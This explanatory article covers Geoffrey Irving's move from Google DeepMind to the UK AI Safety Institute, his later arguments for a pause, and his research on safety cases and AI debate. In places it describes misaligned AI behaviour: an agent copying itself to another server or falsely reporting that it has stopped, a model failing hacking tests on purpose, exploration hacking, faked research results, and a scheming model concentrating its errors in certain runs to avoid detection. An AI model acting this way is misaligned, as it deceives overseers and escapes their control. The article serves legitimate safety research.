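# Geoffrey Irving's move from Google DeepMind to the UK AI Safety Institute

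## The move and its background

Geoffrey Irving is a computer scientist who works on AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. In December 2023, he was leading a safety team at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, when he agreed to become a research director at the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the British government had founded a month earlier. He started work there in April 2024, later became chief scientist, and announced in May 2026 that he was leaving. He then co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation.

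Irving has worked on AI safety inside companies that build the most advanced systems, in government, and in independent organisations. He says other researchers considering a similar move often ask him about it. Most of the evidence on why he moved and what he got done afterwards comes from his own essays and interviews.

### The problem and its vocabulary

Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI model to write a program that schedules operations across twelve theatres. The model produces forty thousand lines of code. The manager can read a little code but could not have written this program, and she has a week to decide whether to switch it on.

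Alignment is the problem of making an AI system do what people intend, including when they cannot check its work. In TIME's profile *Geoffrey Irving* (2024), Irving describes it as "making the machines do what we want". A hospital manager who has an AI model write a scheduling program can run it on last month's bookings and see that the schedules look sensible. She would still know little about how the program would handle a month unlike any the hospital has had before, or whether some passage deep in the code serves a purpose she never asked for. An honest mistake by the model and a deliberate back door would look much the same to her.

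The model that wrote the program is probably a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The label applies to different models as the technology improves, and a frontier model from 2023 is now far behind. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that houses AISI, admitted in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that people contest the term. It also included in the institute's scope some narrower systems with a high potential for harm.

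An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards hold. Before the hospital buys anything, a tester might set the model a thousand small programming tasks with known answers, which measures capability. The tester might also ask it for a computer virus, using various tricks to get round a refusal, which measures the safeguards. Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, an anniversary essay by AISI's then director and chief technology officer, described three kinds of test that the institute ran:

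- automated benchmarks, which put hundreds of questions to a model for a quick reading of its abilities
- red-teaming, in which experts on a particular threat probe the model through scenarios
- human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials and measure whether novices, say, get better at a potentially harmful task when they have AI to help

By its own count, AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year. It stressed that a good result did not certify a model as safe, and DSIT had warned from the start that evaluations might have fundamental limits. In the hospital case, for example, a model can pass all thousand small tasks and still get something badly wrong in forty thousand lines of code that nobody has tested in real use.

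Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against people's intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Suppose the hospital keeps the model running as an agent that maintains the schedule, and the manager later decides to shut it down. The hospital has lost control if the agent has copied itself to another server, or falsely reports that it has stopped, and nobody can put this right. DSIT wanted the institute to look for abilities of this kind: deceiving human operators, replicating autonomously and adapting to attempts to intervene. Irving, who takes the threat seriously, acknowledged in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that there is "wide disagreement about the plausibility of the threat and its details".

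The manager still cannot judge the program on her own. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided, usually with the help of AI. A second model could read all forty thousand lines of the program and point her to the one that can book two patients into the same theatre at the same time, which she can then check herself. Irving told Reed (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the idea is to have models supervise themselves, so that people can keep pace as the models get stronger. His best-known proposal of this type is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

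### Irving's earlier posts

Irving came to machine learning from computational physics and geometry, and his earlier employers included Pixar and Weta Digital, according to LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*. He then co-led N2Formal at Google Brain, a team that trained neural networks to prove theorems. At OpenAI he led the Reflection Team, which worked on language model alignment and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. At DeepMind he led the Scalable Alignment Team.

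The DeepMind team tried to make highly capable AI systems do what people want even where people have trouble telling what that is, so it targeted the subtle biases, factual errors and deceptive behaviour that a human judge would miss. In a May 2022 recruiting post for DeepMind, Rohin Shah and Irving explained that the team's approach was to have AI systems explain and criticise their own work, and to use those criticisms to help human supervisors.

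### Three dates for one move

Irving wrote in 2026 that he left DeepMind to join AISI in December 2023 and "officially started in April 2024". Short accounts tend to date the move to "late 2023", which is when he decided to join. The government announced his appointment on 5 February 2024. The trade site UKTN still described him as a current DeepMind employee when it reported the news in *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*, so December is best read as the month in which he accepted the post. His own statement is the only evidence for December, but the February announcement is on the official record, and he had already given April as his starting date in *Why I joined AISI*, an essay he wrote for the institute's website later in 2024. He explained there that he joined because safety research was progressing too slowly and too few people were working on coordination between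 companies and governments.

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chaired the institute, announced the move. In *Third progress report*, Hogarth (2024) recalled that when he was hiring for the institute's predecessor in July 2023, a potential recruit told him he might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Geoffrey Irving. Hogarth was promoting a new hire, and the story should be read with that in mind, but the recruit's doubt was reasonable. The department employed only one AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June 2023, as he recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024).

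### The institute in early 2024

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. In November, Sunak's government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration there that AI "poses significant risks", and nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The government then made the Taskforce permanent and renamed it AISI.

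The new institute sat inside DSIT and was not a regulator. DSIT gave it three initial functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, driving foundational safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. DSIT also promised to fund it at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level each year until the end of the decade, if the institute could show it still needed the money.

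The institute was small when Irving agreed to join. Hogarth reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. On the same day UKTN, citing the department, reported 24 researchers and a plan to triple the number. By May the institute had more than 30. It had begun to test companies' models before release, and its evaluations covered four areas: misuse, especially for chemical, biological and cyber attacks; effects on individuals and society; semi-autonomous systems; and the strength of safeguards.

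Irving was one of three research directors. Yarin Gal, an associate professor, already held the title. Chris Summerfield, professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, joined at about the same time to lead the work on societal impacts. He had collaborated with DeepMind since it was a small start-up. The institute had announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director the previous October, but Hogarth now wrote that the institute and Chowdhury would "find other ways of collaborating". David Krueger, an academic who had helped to set up the Taskforce, was returning to university research and advocacy.

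The four areas of testing did not include the kind of alignment research Irving had led at DeepMind. Irving recalled that when he arrived, most of the technical work was evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards. DSIT's founding paper also allowed the institute to pursue new approaches to safer AI that other researchers were neglecting. Irving first used this freedom to pursue safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

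### A new title and a new name

The date Irving became chief scientist is harder to establish. He was still a research director in May 2024, when the institute listed him in that role alongside Gal and Summerfield. His undated profile on a forum for alignment researchers describes him as "Chief Scientist at the UK AI Safety Institute", and the institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He was therefore most likely promoted between late May 2024 and mid-February 2025, though the profile may have used the old name after the change. In his own account, Irving was "Research Director and then Chief Scientist", but he gives no date for the promotion.

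On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had taken office in July 2024, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. He named chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. His list did not include alignment or loss of control, the subjects closest to Irving's work, but the AI Security Institute's *About* page still includes alignment and the control of misaligned systems among its research areas.

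### Departure and the launch of Resolution

On 15 May 2026, Irving announced that he would soon leave AISI. He said he was returning to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and had mixed feelings about leaving, because AISI had been his favourite job so far. He said he would stay on as an adviser and start a nonprofit for alignment research. His last day is uncertain, but he had left by 29 June, when he spoke to Reed about his time at the institute in the past tense.

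The nonprofit launched in June under the name Sequent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reported the launch in his newsletter on 15 June (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). He described it as researchers from AISI's alignment team joining forces with Timaeus, a start-up that works on the theory of alignment. About two weeks after the launch, the founders changed the name to Resolution because they had discovered that another start-up, only about a month older than theirs, was already called Sequent. Irving ruefully noted in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a friend and former colleague of his was behind the other start-up.

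Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau left AISI's alignment team to join Irving on the founding team of the new organisation, Resolution, and more of their colleagues were due to follow. The alignment team had run the Alignment Project, a £30 million fund that pays outside researchers to work on alignment. Four people joined the founding team from Timaeus, including Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who had given up a tenured post to work on alignment. Resolution planned a large office in Berkeley, with some staff working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere, and hoped to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its research directors were to report to Irving.

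The founders thought artificial superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, might arrive within a few years. Under the heading "Alignment is not on track", they made the slightly milder claim that it was unclear whether alignment would be ready by then. They wanted what they called higher confidence, meaning principled reasons, available before anyone trains a superintelligence, to expect that good behaviour in situations people control will carry over to situations they don't. The hospital manager lacks such reasons if her only evidence is a good result on last month's bookings. The founders knew of no single line of research likely to supply this confidence, so they proposed to pursue several at once and automate as much of the work as they could.

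In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution reported that the philanthropic funder had committed $108 million outright and a further $52 million that would depend on hiring and computing needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmation of the grant. By comparison, the AI Security Institute puts its own funding at £66 million per financial year.

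## Why Irving left an AI company, and the case for others to follow

When he moved to AISI, Irving thought that alignment was solvable but that companies might build very powerful AI before anyone solved it. In *Why I joined AISI*, he explained why this led him into government. The piece ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs at the institute, so it is partly a recruiting pitch.

### The argument of 2024

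Irving was hopeful about many approaches to safety, at least in principle, but every approach he knew of still had to pass some important conceptual or experimental milestone before anyone could rely on it with confidence. Researchers had known about many of these problems for years but had made slow progress on them, while AI advanced quickly. If good solutions are likely to exist but to arrive late, extra time is very valuable.

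Irving believed that most staff and leaders at AI companies meant well, but that the market constantly pushed them to put speed ahead of caution. A company that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals. He told TIME in September 2024 that even companies that want to put safety ahead of economic pressure "are not in a position where that's easy to do". He thought governments could help companies slow down together, and could bring risks and uncertainties into the open so that society could make informed decisions. As evidence, he cited AISI's part in the commitments from the international summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. This evidence is fairly weak, because the companies' promises to give AISI early access to their models were voluntary.

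Irving relied on a separate claim, about staffing, to argue that a machine learning researcher should be the one to go. He wrote that every kind of safety work was short of people, but that the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially of senior researchers. He therefore expected to have much more impact at AISI than on a company's safety team. He discussed the decision with "a lot of people", and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. He did not say how many he asked or who they were, so we can conclude only that the move looked sensible to the people he chose to consult.

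Irving had a more personal reason too. Safety work inside a company also speeds up AI, for instance because a model that follows instructions more reliably is a better product. Irving had hoped the safety benefits would outweigh this, and in 2024 he still thought that in many cases they did. But living with these arguments day to day had made him uneasy, and he was relieved to do work he was confident was good overall.

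### Diminishing returns

By June 2026 Irving was recommending the move to others. Tom Reed asked him on the 80,000 Hours podcast whether worried researchers who stayed at AI companies were making a mistake. Irving answered that "on the margin they are in fact wrong", and that many of them should leave for governments, though a nonprofit would also do. He added that it would probably be bad if everyone left at once. By then he was chief scientist of a nonprofit that was hiring safety researchers, so he stood to gain if people took the advice.

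He had made the same qualification in 2024, writing that more technical safety researchers should work close to policy but that it would be bad if all of them did. In May 2024, *Akash's Shortform* similarly urged people at AI companies to consider quitting for government and policy work. Akash thought competitive pressure dominated governance work inside companies, while governments were still unsure what to do and open to advice.

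"On the margin" means the argument is about what one more person adds, given where everyone else already works. Irving gave no figures, so the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a company has 200 safety researchers and a government institute has 19. Suppose also that a group's value grows with the logarithm of its size, so that each doubling adds the same amount. If *n* is the number of people and *k* measures how valuable that kind of group is, then:

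value = *k* × ln(*n*)

The last person to join adds *k* × ln(*n* / (*n* − 1)), or roughly *k*/*n*. The company's 200th researcher adds about 0.005*k*. If she moved, she would be the institute's 20th researcher and would add about 0.051*k* there, roughly ten times as much. For her to do equal good by staying, *k* would have to be about ten times as large at the company, meaning that a group there would have to be worth about ten times as much as an institute group of the same size.

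By the same formula, a mass exit would be a mistake. With *k* equal to 1 in both places, the two groups start with a combined value of 8.2. The total rises to 9.4 if the researchers split evenly, with about 110 in each place, but falls to 5.4 if all but one of the company's researchers leave. If *k* is three times as large at the company, further moves stop raising the total once the company's group is only three times the size of the institute's, which happens after about 36 departures.

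Small changes to the assumptions move the break-even point a long way:

| Assumption | How many times as large *k* must be at the company for her to break even |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic value, 200th researcher against 20th | about 10 |
| Value grows with the square root of group size instead | about 3 |
| She is half as productive outside the company | about 5 |
| Faster AI progress cancels a quarter of the benefit of company safety work | about 14 |
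| Only 20 of the company's 200 work on her problem, and her value depends on that smaller group | 1 |

The last row matters most. If the company's 200 researchers are interchangeable, she is one of 200. If they form ten separate teams of 20, each on a different problem, the advantage of leaving disappears. Real companies are presumably somewhere in between, but nobody in this debate has measured where.

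The formula also leaves out hiring. If the company can replace her with someone nearly as good, it loses very little when she leaves. The institute might also have filled its vacancy with someone else, but Irving told Reed that AISI found it much easier to hire strong junior people than senior researchers, so a senior recruit is harder to replace there. The formula may overstate the value of joining a very small team, though. A logarithm gives the largest gains to the smallest groups, but a very small team may be of little use until it has enough people to work together. Irving seems to accept this, since he wants teams of "critical-mass size" at Resolution.

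### Reasons to stay

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving acknowledges that some research needs things only a company has, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at full scale and full access to the inner workings of the most capable models. A researcher whose experiments cannot run anywhere else would get almost nothing done outside the company, however badly government needs staff.

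Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of large models, seriously considered starting a security nonprofit before he joined Anthropic. He had several potential funders and had worked out much of the logistics. He also briefly considered a university post. In *Career Update*, Carlini explains that he chose Anthropic mainly because he expected to have the most impact in the near term at "a company actually training large models". This is a good reason for someone with his specialty, but it applies less to researchers who work on theory or who can experiment on smaller, openly available models. Carlini was also not committing himself for long, since he thought any plan beyond a year was unrealistic.

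Joe Carlsmith has written one of the fullest recent defences of safety work inside an AI company. He spent almost seven years at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, where he led research on the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he left for Anthropic to help design the document that sets out the character and intended behaviour of its AI model, Claude. Carlsmith (2025) argued in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that his background suited him especially well to this work, and that the stakes were rising as AI systems gained influence. Such a job gives a researcher direct influence over a product that very many people use. He also wanted closer contact with frontier development, which he had been writing about from a distance.

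Carlsmith wrote that AI companies are also unusually well placed to study alignment on frontier models and publish the results, demonstrate alarming behaviour in AI models, set good norms for the industry, and argue for regulation. But he was wary of counting on Anthropic to do any of this where it would cost the company a lot of money. In 2024, Irving had the same worry about market pressure.

Seven months before Irving's interview, Carlsmith considered the objection that Anthropic already takes up too much of the field's safety talent. He called it a real concern, and a reason for people to think hard about working for nonprofits, governments and other companies. He answered that this particular work was notably better for him to do at Anthropic, and that having many safety researchers in one place has some benefits, such as colleagues with a similar focus. Beyond that, he wrote, he was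 "mostly just biting the bullet". So he largely accepts that returns diminish as more safety researchers join Anthropic, and his case for going depends on how well the job fits him.

Irving is suspicious of the argument that a researcher is uniquely suited to their current work. He told Reed on 80,000 Hours that people tend to see themselves as "kind of a special snowflake" and conclude that they must stay because nobody else is pursuing their particular agenda. He suggested they define themselves a little less narrowly. A safety researcher probably has broad knowledge and could advise a government on many subjects, and the company would probably pick up the abandoned work "to some degree".

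In the invented example, Irving is telling the researcher to count herself among the 200, not the 20. His own career lends this some support, because his work at AISI shifted from mostly safety cases to mostly broad advice. But his qualifier "to some degree" is vague. If the researcher's project mattered and the company drops it when she leaves, she was right to think she was hard to replace. Irving's advice suits generalists best and is weaker for someone like Carlsmith, who took a specific job that he had good reason to think he would do well.

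Another common reply is that somebody should be inside to raise the alarm if a company is about to do something dangerous. Joe Rogero, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has some sympathy for this idea, but in *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (2025) he doubted that it would work well for most people who take such jobs, because he expected companies to reserve key information for senior researchers and to restrict access further as the stakes rose. That is a good reason for a junior engineer not to join a company in the hope of becoming a whistleblower. But it counts against Irving's argument, because the senior researchers he most wants to move into government are also the ones most likely to see a warning sign.

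People can also move later. According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, former employees of leading AI companies generally have strong job prospects, and a wide range of people respect their opinions. The guide also warns that an AI-related catastrophe could damage the companies' reputations and their staff's job prospects, and that some government jobs might become harder to get, though many former employees still get them. Irving had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he went to AISI, so his advice makes most sense for people who already have similar experience and is less useful to new graduates deciding where to start.

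### What Irving took back

When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, which had more computing power and better access to frontier models. In *Reflections on AISI*, he called this "a bad take" and wrote that there was far more room for independent research than he had realised. He blamed the "blinders" he had acquired at AI companies.

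Irving's explanation is that people at a company easily come to think the research that runs most smoothly there matters most. Shared tastes and some groupthink then narrow the range of research further. He thought it was far from clear that this narrow set of strategies would be enough, and he thought outside organisations might supply the ones that work.

On the podcast he gave theory as his main example of what is missing. He said AI companies do hardly any of it because they have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work. He acknowledged that the companies might be right, and wanted the field to pursue both approaches. Resolution's founders argued similarly that the companies' experimental programmes were unlikely to give confidence in a superintelligence before anyone trained it.

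This changes the careers argument in two ways. A researcher who leaves a company can keep doing research, so leaving means giving up less than Irving assumed in 2023. And an outside group that tries neglected methods adds something that a 201st researcher inside a company probably would not, even if the group has no connection to any government. Irving made the same point about AISI, writing that some of its work was good because it was part of the British government, and some simply because it was an independent organisation full of talented people.

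The evidence for the retraction is mostly Irving's own experience, and he published the retraction just as he was about to start Resolution, an independent research organisation. Resolution plans to do theory and small to medium-sized experiments, with no large training runs. It pays well above the usual rates at nonprofits and universities but does not try to match the shares that leading AI companies offer. If those companies find its results useful, that would be better evidence for his revised view than his own recollections.

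He did not take back his original reasons for joining AISI, and wrote in May 2026 that they still held.

### From coordination to a pause

Irving wanted more time for safety research in 2024, and by June 2026 he thought very little was left. He told Reed on 80,000 Hours that his most likely scenario was full superintelligence within two to three years. AI models were already very good at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. Like many people, Irving expected them to lag on fuzzier skills such as intuition and open-ended planning, but not by several years, because companies keep learning from how customers use their models and the models are getting better at producing training data.

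Reed objected that it might take ten years to gather enough data on tasks like running a company or an election campaign. Irving agreed that it might and said he hoped it would. His forecast was a judgement based on experience. He knew of no good public measure of progress on such tasks, and he admitted that being a researcher might affect his view of how broad the skills used in AI research are.

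Asked when AI companies should slow down, Irving said "now", and added that a careful analysis would probably put the right date in the past. He thought it might take the agreement of fewer than ten people: the heads of the leading companies, perhaps some people in China, and the leaders of a couple of countries. One company would find it hard to slow down alone, but by taking a stand it might bring the others much closer to agreement. Company leaders wanted to talk only about joint action. Irving saw some merit in their position but also thought it was convenient for them.

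He described three levels of government action. Any government can work alone on defences against biological or cyber attacks. Governments could also arrange a pause of at least a few months just before a company trains a very dangerous model, or negotiate a longer slowdown by treaty. Even the short pause could matter a good deal for alignment, because the methods that work may be two to ten times slower than the ones that don't, and a company in a flat-out race cannot easily take the extra time.

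Irving accepted that slowing down would mean giving up some benefits, since stronger models would do more things better and more cheaply. He thought the existing models would still drive growth for years, because businesses had barely begun to learn how to use them. He based this on his own experience with the models and on what he had read about other people's. He had no settled view on whether to restrict research, chips or the release of products. He expected any slowdown to affect some companies more than others, and did not think it would stop progress altogether.

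The subject became much more prominent in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Several company leaders also backed a slowdown that month (The Irish Times, 2026, *'I told you so' will be too late when it comes to AI*).

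On 3 October Irving made his own case to a general audience in the TIME article *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026). He put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and expected the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. In 2024 he had wanted to bring uncertainties into the open so that governments could make informed decisions. Now he doubted that the most basic disagreements about AI would be settled before it was too late to change course. He wrote that people would have to act without the answers, and that the time to pause AI development was now.

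Irving thought an AI system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone. The news summary *Media Monitor* (2026) lists them as hacking, persuading people to act for it, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AI agents. Irving considered these very close to abilities that companies deliberately train. His estimate also reflects separate uncertainties about whether a system would try to use them that way and how people would respond.

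He did not claim the 50% was precise. He meant it to show how many fundamental questions remain open, so someone who thinks the evidence already favours one side will give a different number. But the case for holding back does not depend on the exact figure. Carlsmith, writing as he joined Anthropic, said only that the probability of AI destroying humanity's future was in double digits, yet he too wanted the world to make sure that nobody builds superintelligence until researchers understand far better how to do it safely.

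## Irving's research at AISI: safety cases and debate

When Irving arrived, most of AISI's technical work was testing, which can fairly easily reassure people about a weak model. If a model cannot find security flaws even with expert help, there is no need to ask whether it would exploit them. A model that can find them is harder to judge, because it might or might not misuse that ability. In the 2024 post *Safety cases at AISI*, Irving wrote that existing models lacked the abilities needed for severe harms such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability evaluations were enough for them. Much more capable models might need other kinds of argument and evidence.

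### The parts of a safety case

Irving proposed safety cases for this purpose. He took his definition from a British Ministry of Defence standard, which requires a body of evidence to support the argument that a system is safe. Suppose the hospital wants its AI model to maintain the operating schedule. A very short safety case might look like this:

- Claim: the model cannot do serious damage by breaking into the hospital's other systems.
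- Setting: it runs on one server with no internet connection, and two named employees give it instructions.
- Evidence: it failed all 50 of a set of simple hacking exercises, even after security experts spent a week trying to help it succeed.
- Argument: the hospital's systems are harder to break into than the exercises, so a model that fails the exercises would fail there too.

A critic would look for defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the case. The model might have failed on purpose, for example, or an engineer might later connect the server to the internet.

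Suppose the next version of the model passes 40 of the 50 exercises. It may be well behaved, but the hospital can no longer argue that it is not capable enough to do harm. The hospital would have to show that its safeguards would hold even if the model tried to break in, or that the model would not try. The AI Security Institute published a template for the easier argument, the one based on lack of capability, and called it a proof of concept.

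Irving did not think anyone could yet write a full safety case for models much stronger than those of 2024. He wanted AISI to write sketches based on guesses about the results of future experiments, so that other people could criticize those guesses. He also warned that a red team's failure to break a safeguard means little unless the team was skilled and motivated. One objection was that AI progress might level off before the severe risks arrived. Irving replied that nobody knew, so it made sense to prepare for both possibilities. *Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl et al., 2025), a report Irving co-wrote, argued that safety cases could help demonstrate safety to decision-makers.

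The hardest thing to show is that a capable model would not misbehave, because people cannot check all of its work. Irving already had a candidate method for this: debate, which he had helped invent six years earlier.

### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (2018), which Irving wrote with Christiano and Amodei while all three were at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems through a game. Two AI debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which debater said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards the winner. After training, people can ask for an answer without running the debate.

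The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have picked the wrong place after any of the earlier statements, but never has to weigh every fact about Alaska and Bali, because each debater raises the point that matters most.

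Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to make a false story fit everything the judge can check. The opponent can win by exposing any one flaw in it, whereas human competitive debaters lose marks for points they leave unanswered. Irving and his co-authors said that whether the claim holds in any given setting has to be tested by experiment.

They also proved a theoretical result by replacing the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. On its own, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. But if two debaters with unlimited computing power play perfectly before it, with a polynomial number of turns, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve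 with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation would take exponentially long.

Counting prime numbers shows how this is possible. There are 82,025 primes up to 2²⁰ (about a million). Suppose Alice falsely says there are 82,026. Bob asks how many are in the lower half of the range. If she gives the true figure, 43,390, her total commits her to a false figure for the upper half, and Bob points to that half. They keep halving the range, and after 20 rounds Alice is defending a false statement about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime to rule against her.

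The authors called this an analogy because people are not computer programs and real debaters have limited computing power. In the example, Bob has to know the right count for every range to tell which half contains the lie.

The paper's one formal experiment used small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters had access to the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, received only the few pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit that it named in advance.

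| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater's win rate | Honest win rate if the liar need not commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

Debate helped the judge a lot, and it helped more when the lying debater had to keep to a single claim. But the debaters could not lie about the pixels, and a search program with full access to the judge chose their moves. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people would judge an argument in words.

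### Flaws that nobody can find

Elizabeth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, tested debate with human debaters, who argued about physics problems in front of a human judge who did not know the answers. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tricks that dishonest debaters used, such as evading questions or changing the meaning of a word partway through. The researchers changed the rules to block each trick, until they found one they could not block.

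The remaining trick was the obfuscated argument, a long, plausible but false argument whose flaw neither debater can find. To build one, the liar picks a relevant subclaim that would have about an even chance of being true if the liar's main answer were wrong. The liar defends it, then repeats the process many times. Some of the subclaims are probably false, but neither debater knows which.

If the argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is wrong, a judge who checks one step at random finds the flaw 0.1% of the time. The judge would need about 693 such debates to have an even chance of catching it at least once. The honest debater can protest that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic of a true argument would make the same protest, so the judge sees almost the same thing in both cases.

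Checking at random works much better on arguments that fail only if many steps are wrong. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 of 1,000 steps are faulty, seven random checks have a slightly better than even chance of finding a faulty step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments that are robust in this way or small enough to search. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified with arguments of either kind.

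In 2026 Irving told 80,000 Hours that the problem could affect any scalable oversight method, and that he had not fully understood it until a couple of years earlier.

### Prover-estimator debate

Irving worked on the theory of debate with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which they finished just before Irving accepted the AISI post, removed the need for an honest debater with nearly unlimited computing power. Its new rules let the honest side win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many, but the debaters had to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works.

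Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, brought back short debates and gave the two sides different jobs. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks it is that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right, and splits her claim into a few subclaims.
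3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Alice scores if these new figures contradict his old one in the direction she named, and loses points if they contradict it in the other direction.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 on it for higher stakes.
5. In the last round, human judgement of one simple claim takes the place of Bob's new figures.

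Bob can respond to the false 1,000-step argument without finding the flaw. He can say that the conclusion is almost certainly wrong and that each step is 99.9% likely to be right. These figures are consistent, since one bad step is enough to make the conclusion wrong. If Alice picks a step at random and says his figure is too low, she gains 0.001 points 999 times in 1,000 and loses 0.999 points once, so on average she gains nothing.

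The same vagueness could help a dishonest Bob against a true argument. If all 1,000 steps are right and Bob doubts each by 0.1%, he can still reject the conclusion, and Alice gains only 0.001 points by challenging him. She gains far more if her argument still holds when some steps are wrong, as in the paper's example of a drug that two thirds of published studies found effective. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. Bob must therefore doubt each of them by about 25%, and Alice can gain 0.25 points by challenging any one.

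This sturdiness is the stability condition the proof depends on. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. For the drug, ρ is 4. For a claim that needs all its parts to be true, ρ equals the number of parts.

The main theorem shows that if Alice is honest, knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable way to split the problem, she can guarantee a positive average score against any Bob. If she is dishonest, some Bob with moderately more computing power can limit her average score to roughly that guaranteed amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, even when her argument is unstable. The rules are therefore cautious and may reject a true answer whose only available proof is unstable.

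Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a good enough Bob exists, but their method of constructing him uses the true answers, so nobody can run it. Whether ordinary training would find such a Bob is still unknown. The computation Bob needs also rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round, and one factor in it grows from 64 for two subclaims to about a billion for ten.

An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the mistake. The corrected version is dated July 2026.

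### A safety case built on debate

Irving and his AISI colleagues posted a safety case based on debate on 8 May 2025, nearly six weeks before they announced the new rules it relied on. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research. One copy of the model advises researchers but cannot run code. Another works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The paper focuses mainly on the danger of sabotage, such as faked results.

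The sketch rests on four claims:

| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned to play the debate game well | A proof that good strategies exist, and signs that training has levelled off | No reliable way to rule out exploration hacking |
| Playing well means giving mostly correct answers | A proof about the rules, and trials of human judges | No evidence for stability, and uncertain human judgement |
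| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training through debate | Does not work where a few errors could be disastrous |
| A low error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | The sealed data centre, regular resets and repeated checks of each paper | Subtle sabotage over a long period |

Exploration hacking means that a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. For instance, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues called the lack of a defence against this a major gap. They admitted that they treated exploration hacking as the main obstacle to successful training mostly on a hunch. They left the space for evidence blank, as they did where the case needed evidence of stability.

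The fourth claim depends on how errors are distributed across runs. Suppose the model gets 1% of its actions wrong, takes 200 actions per run, and needs ten bad ones to spoil a paper unnoticed. If errors occur at random, that happens in about one run in 25,000. But over 100 runs, a 1% error rate allows 200 bad actions, and a scheming model that concentrated them in certain runs could spoil 20 papers. The sketch therefore also needs evidence that the model cannot coordinate across runs.

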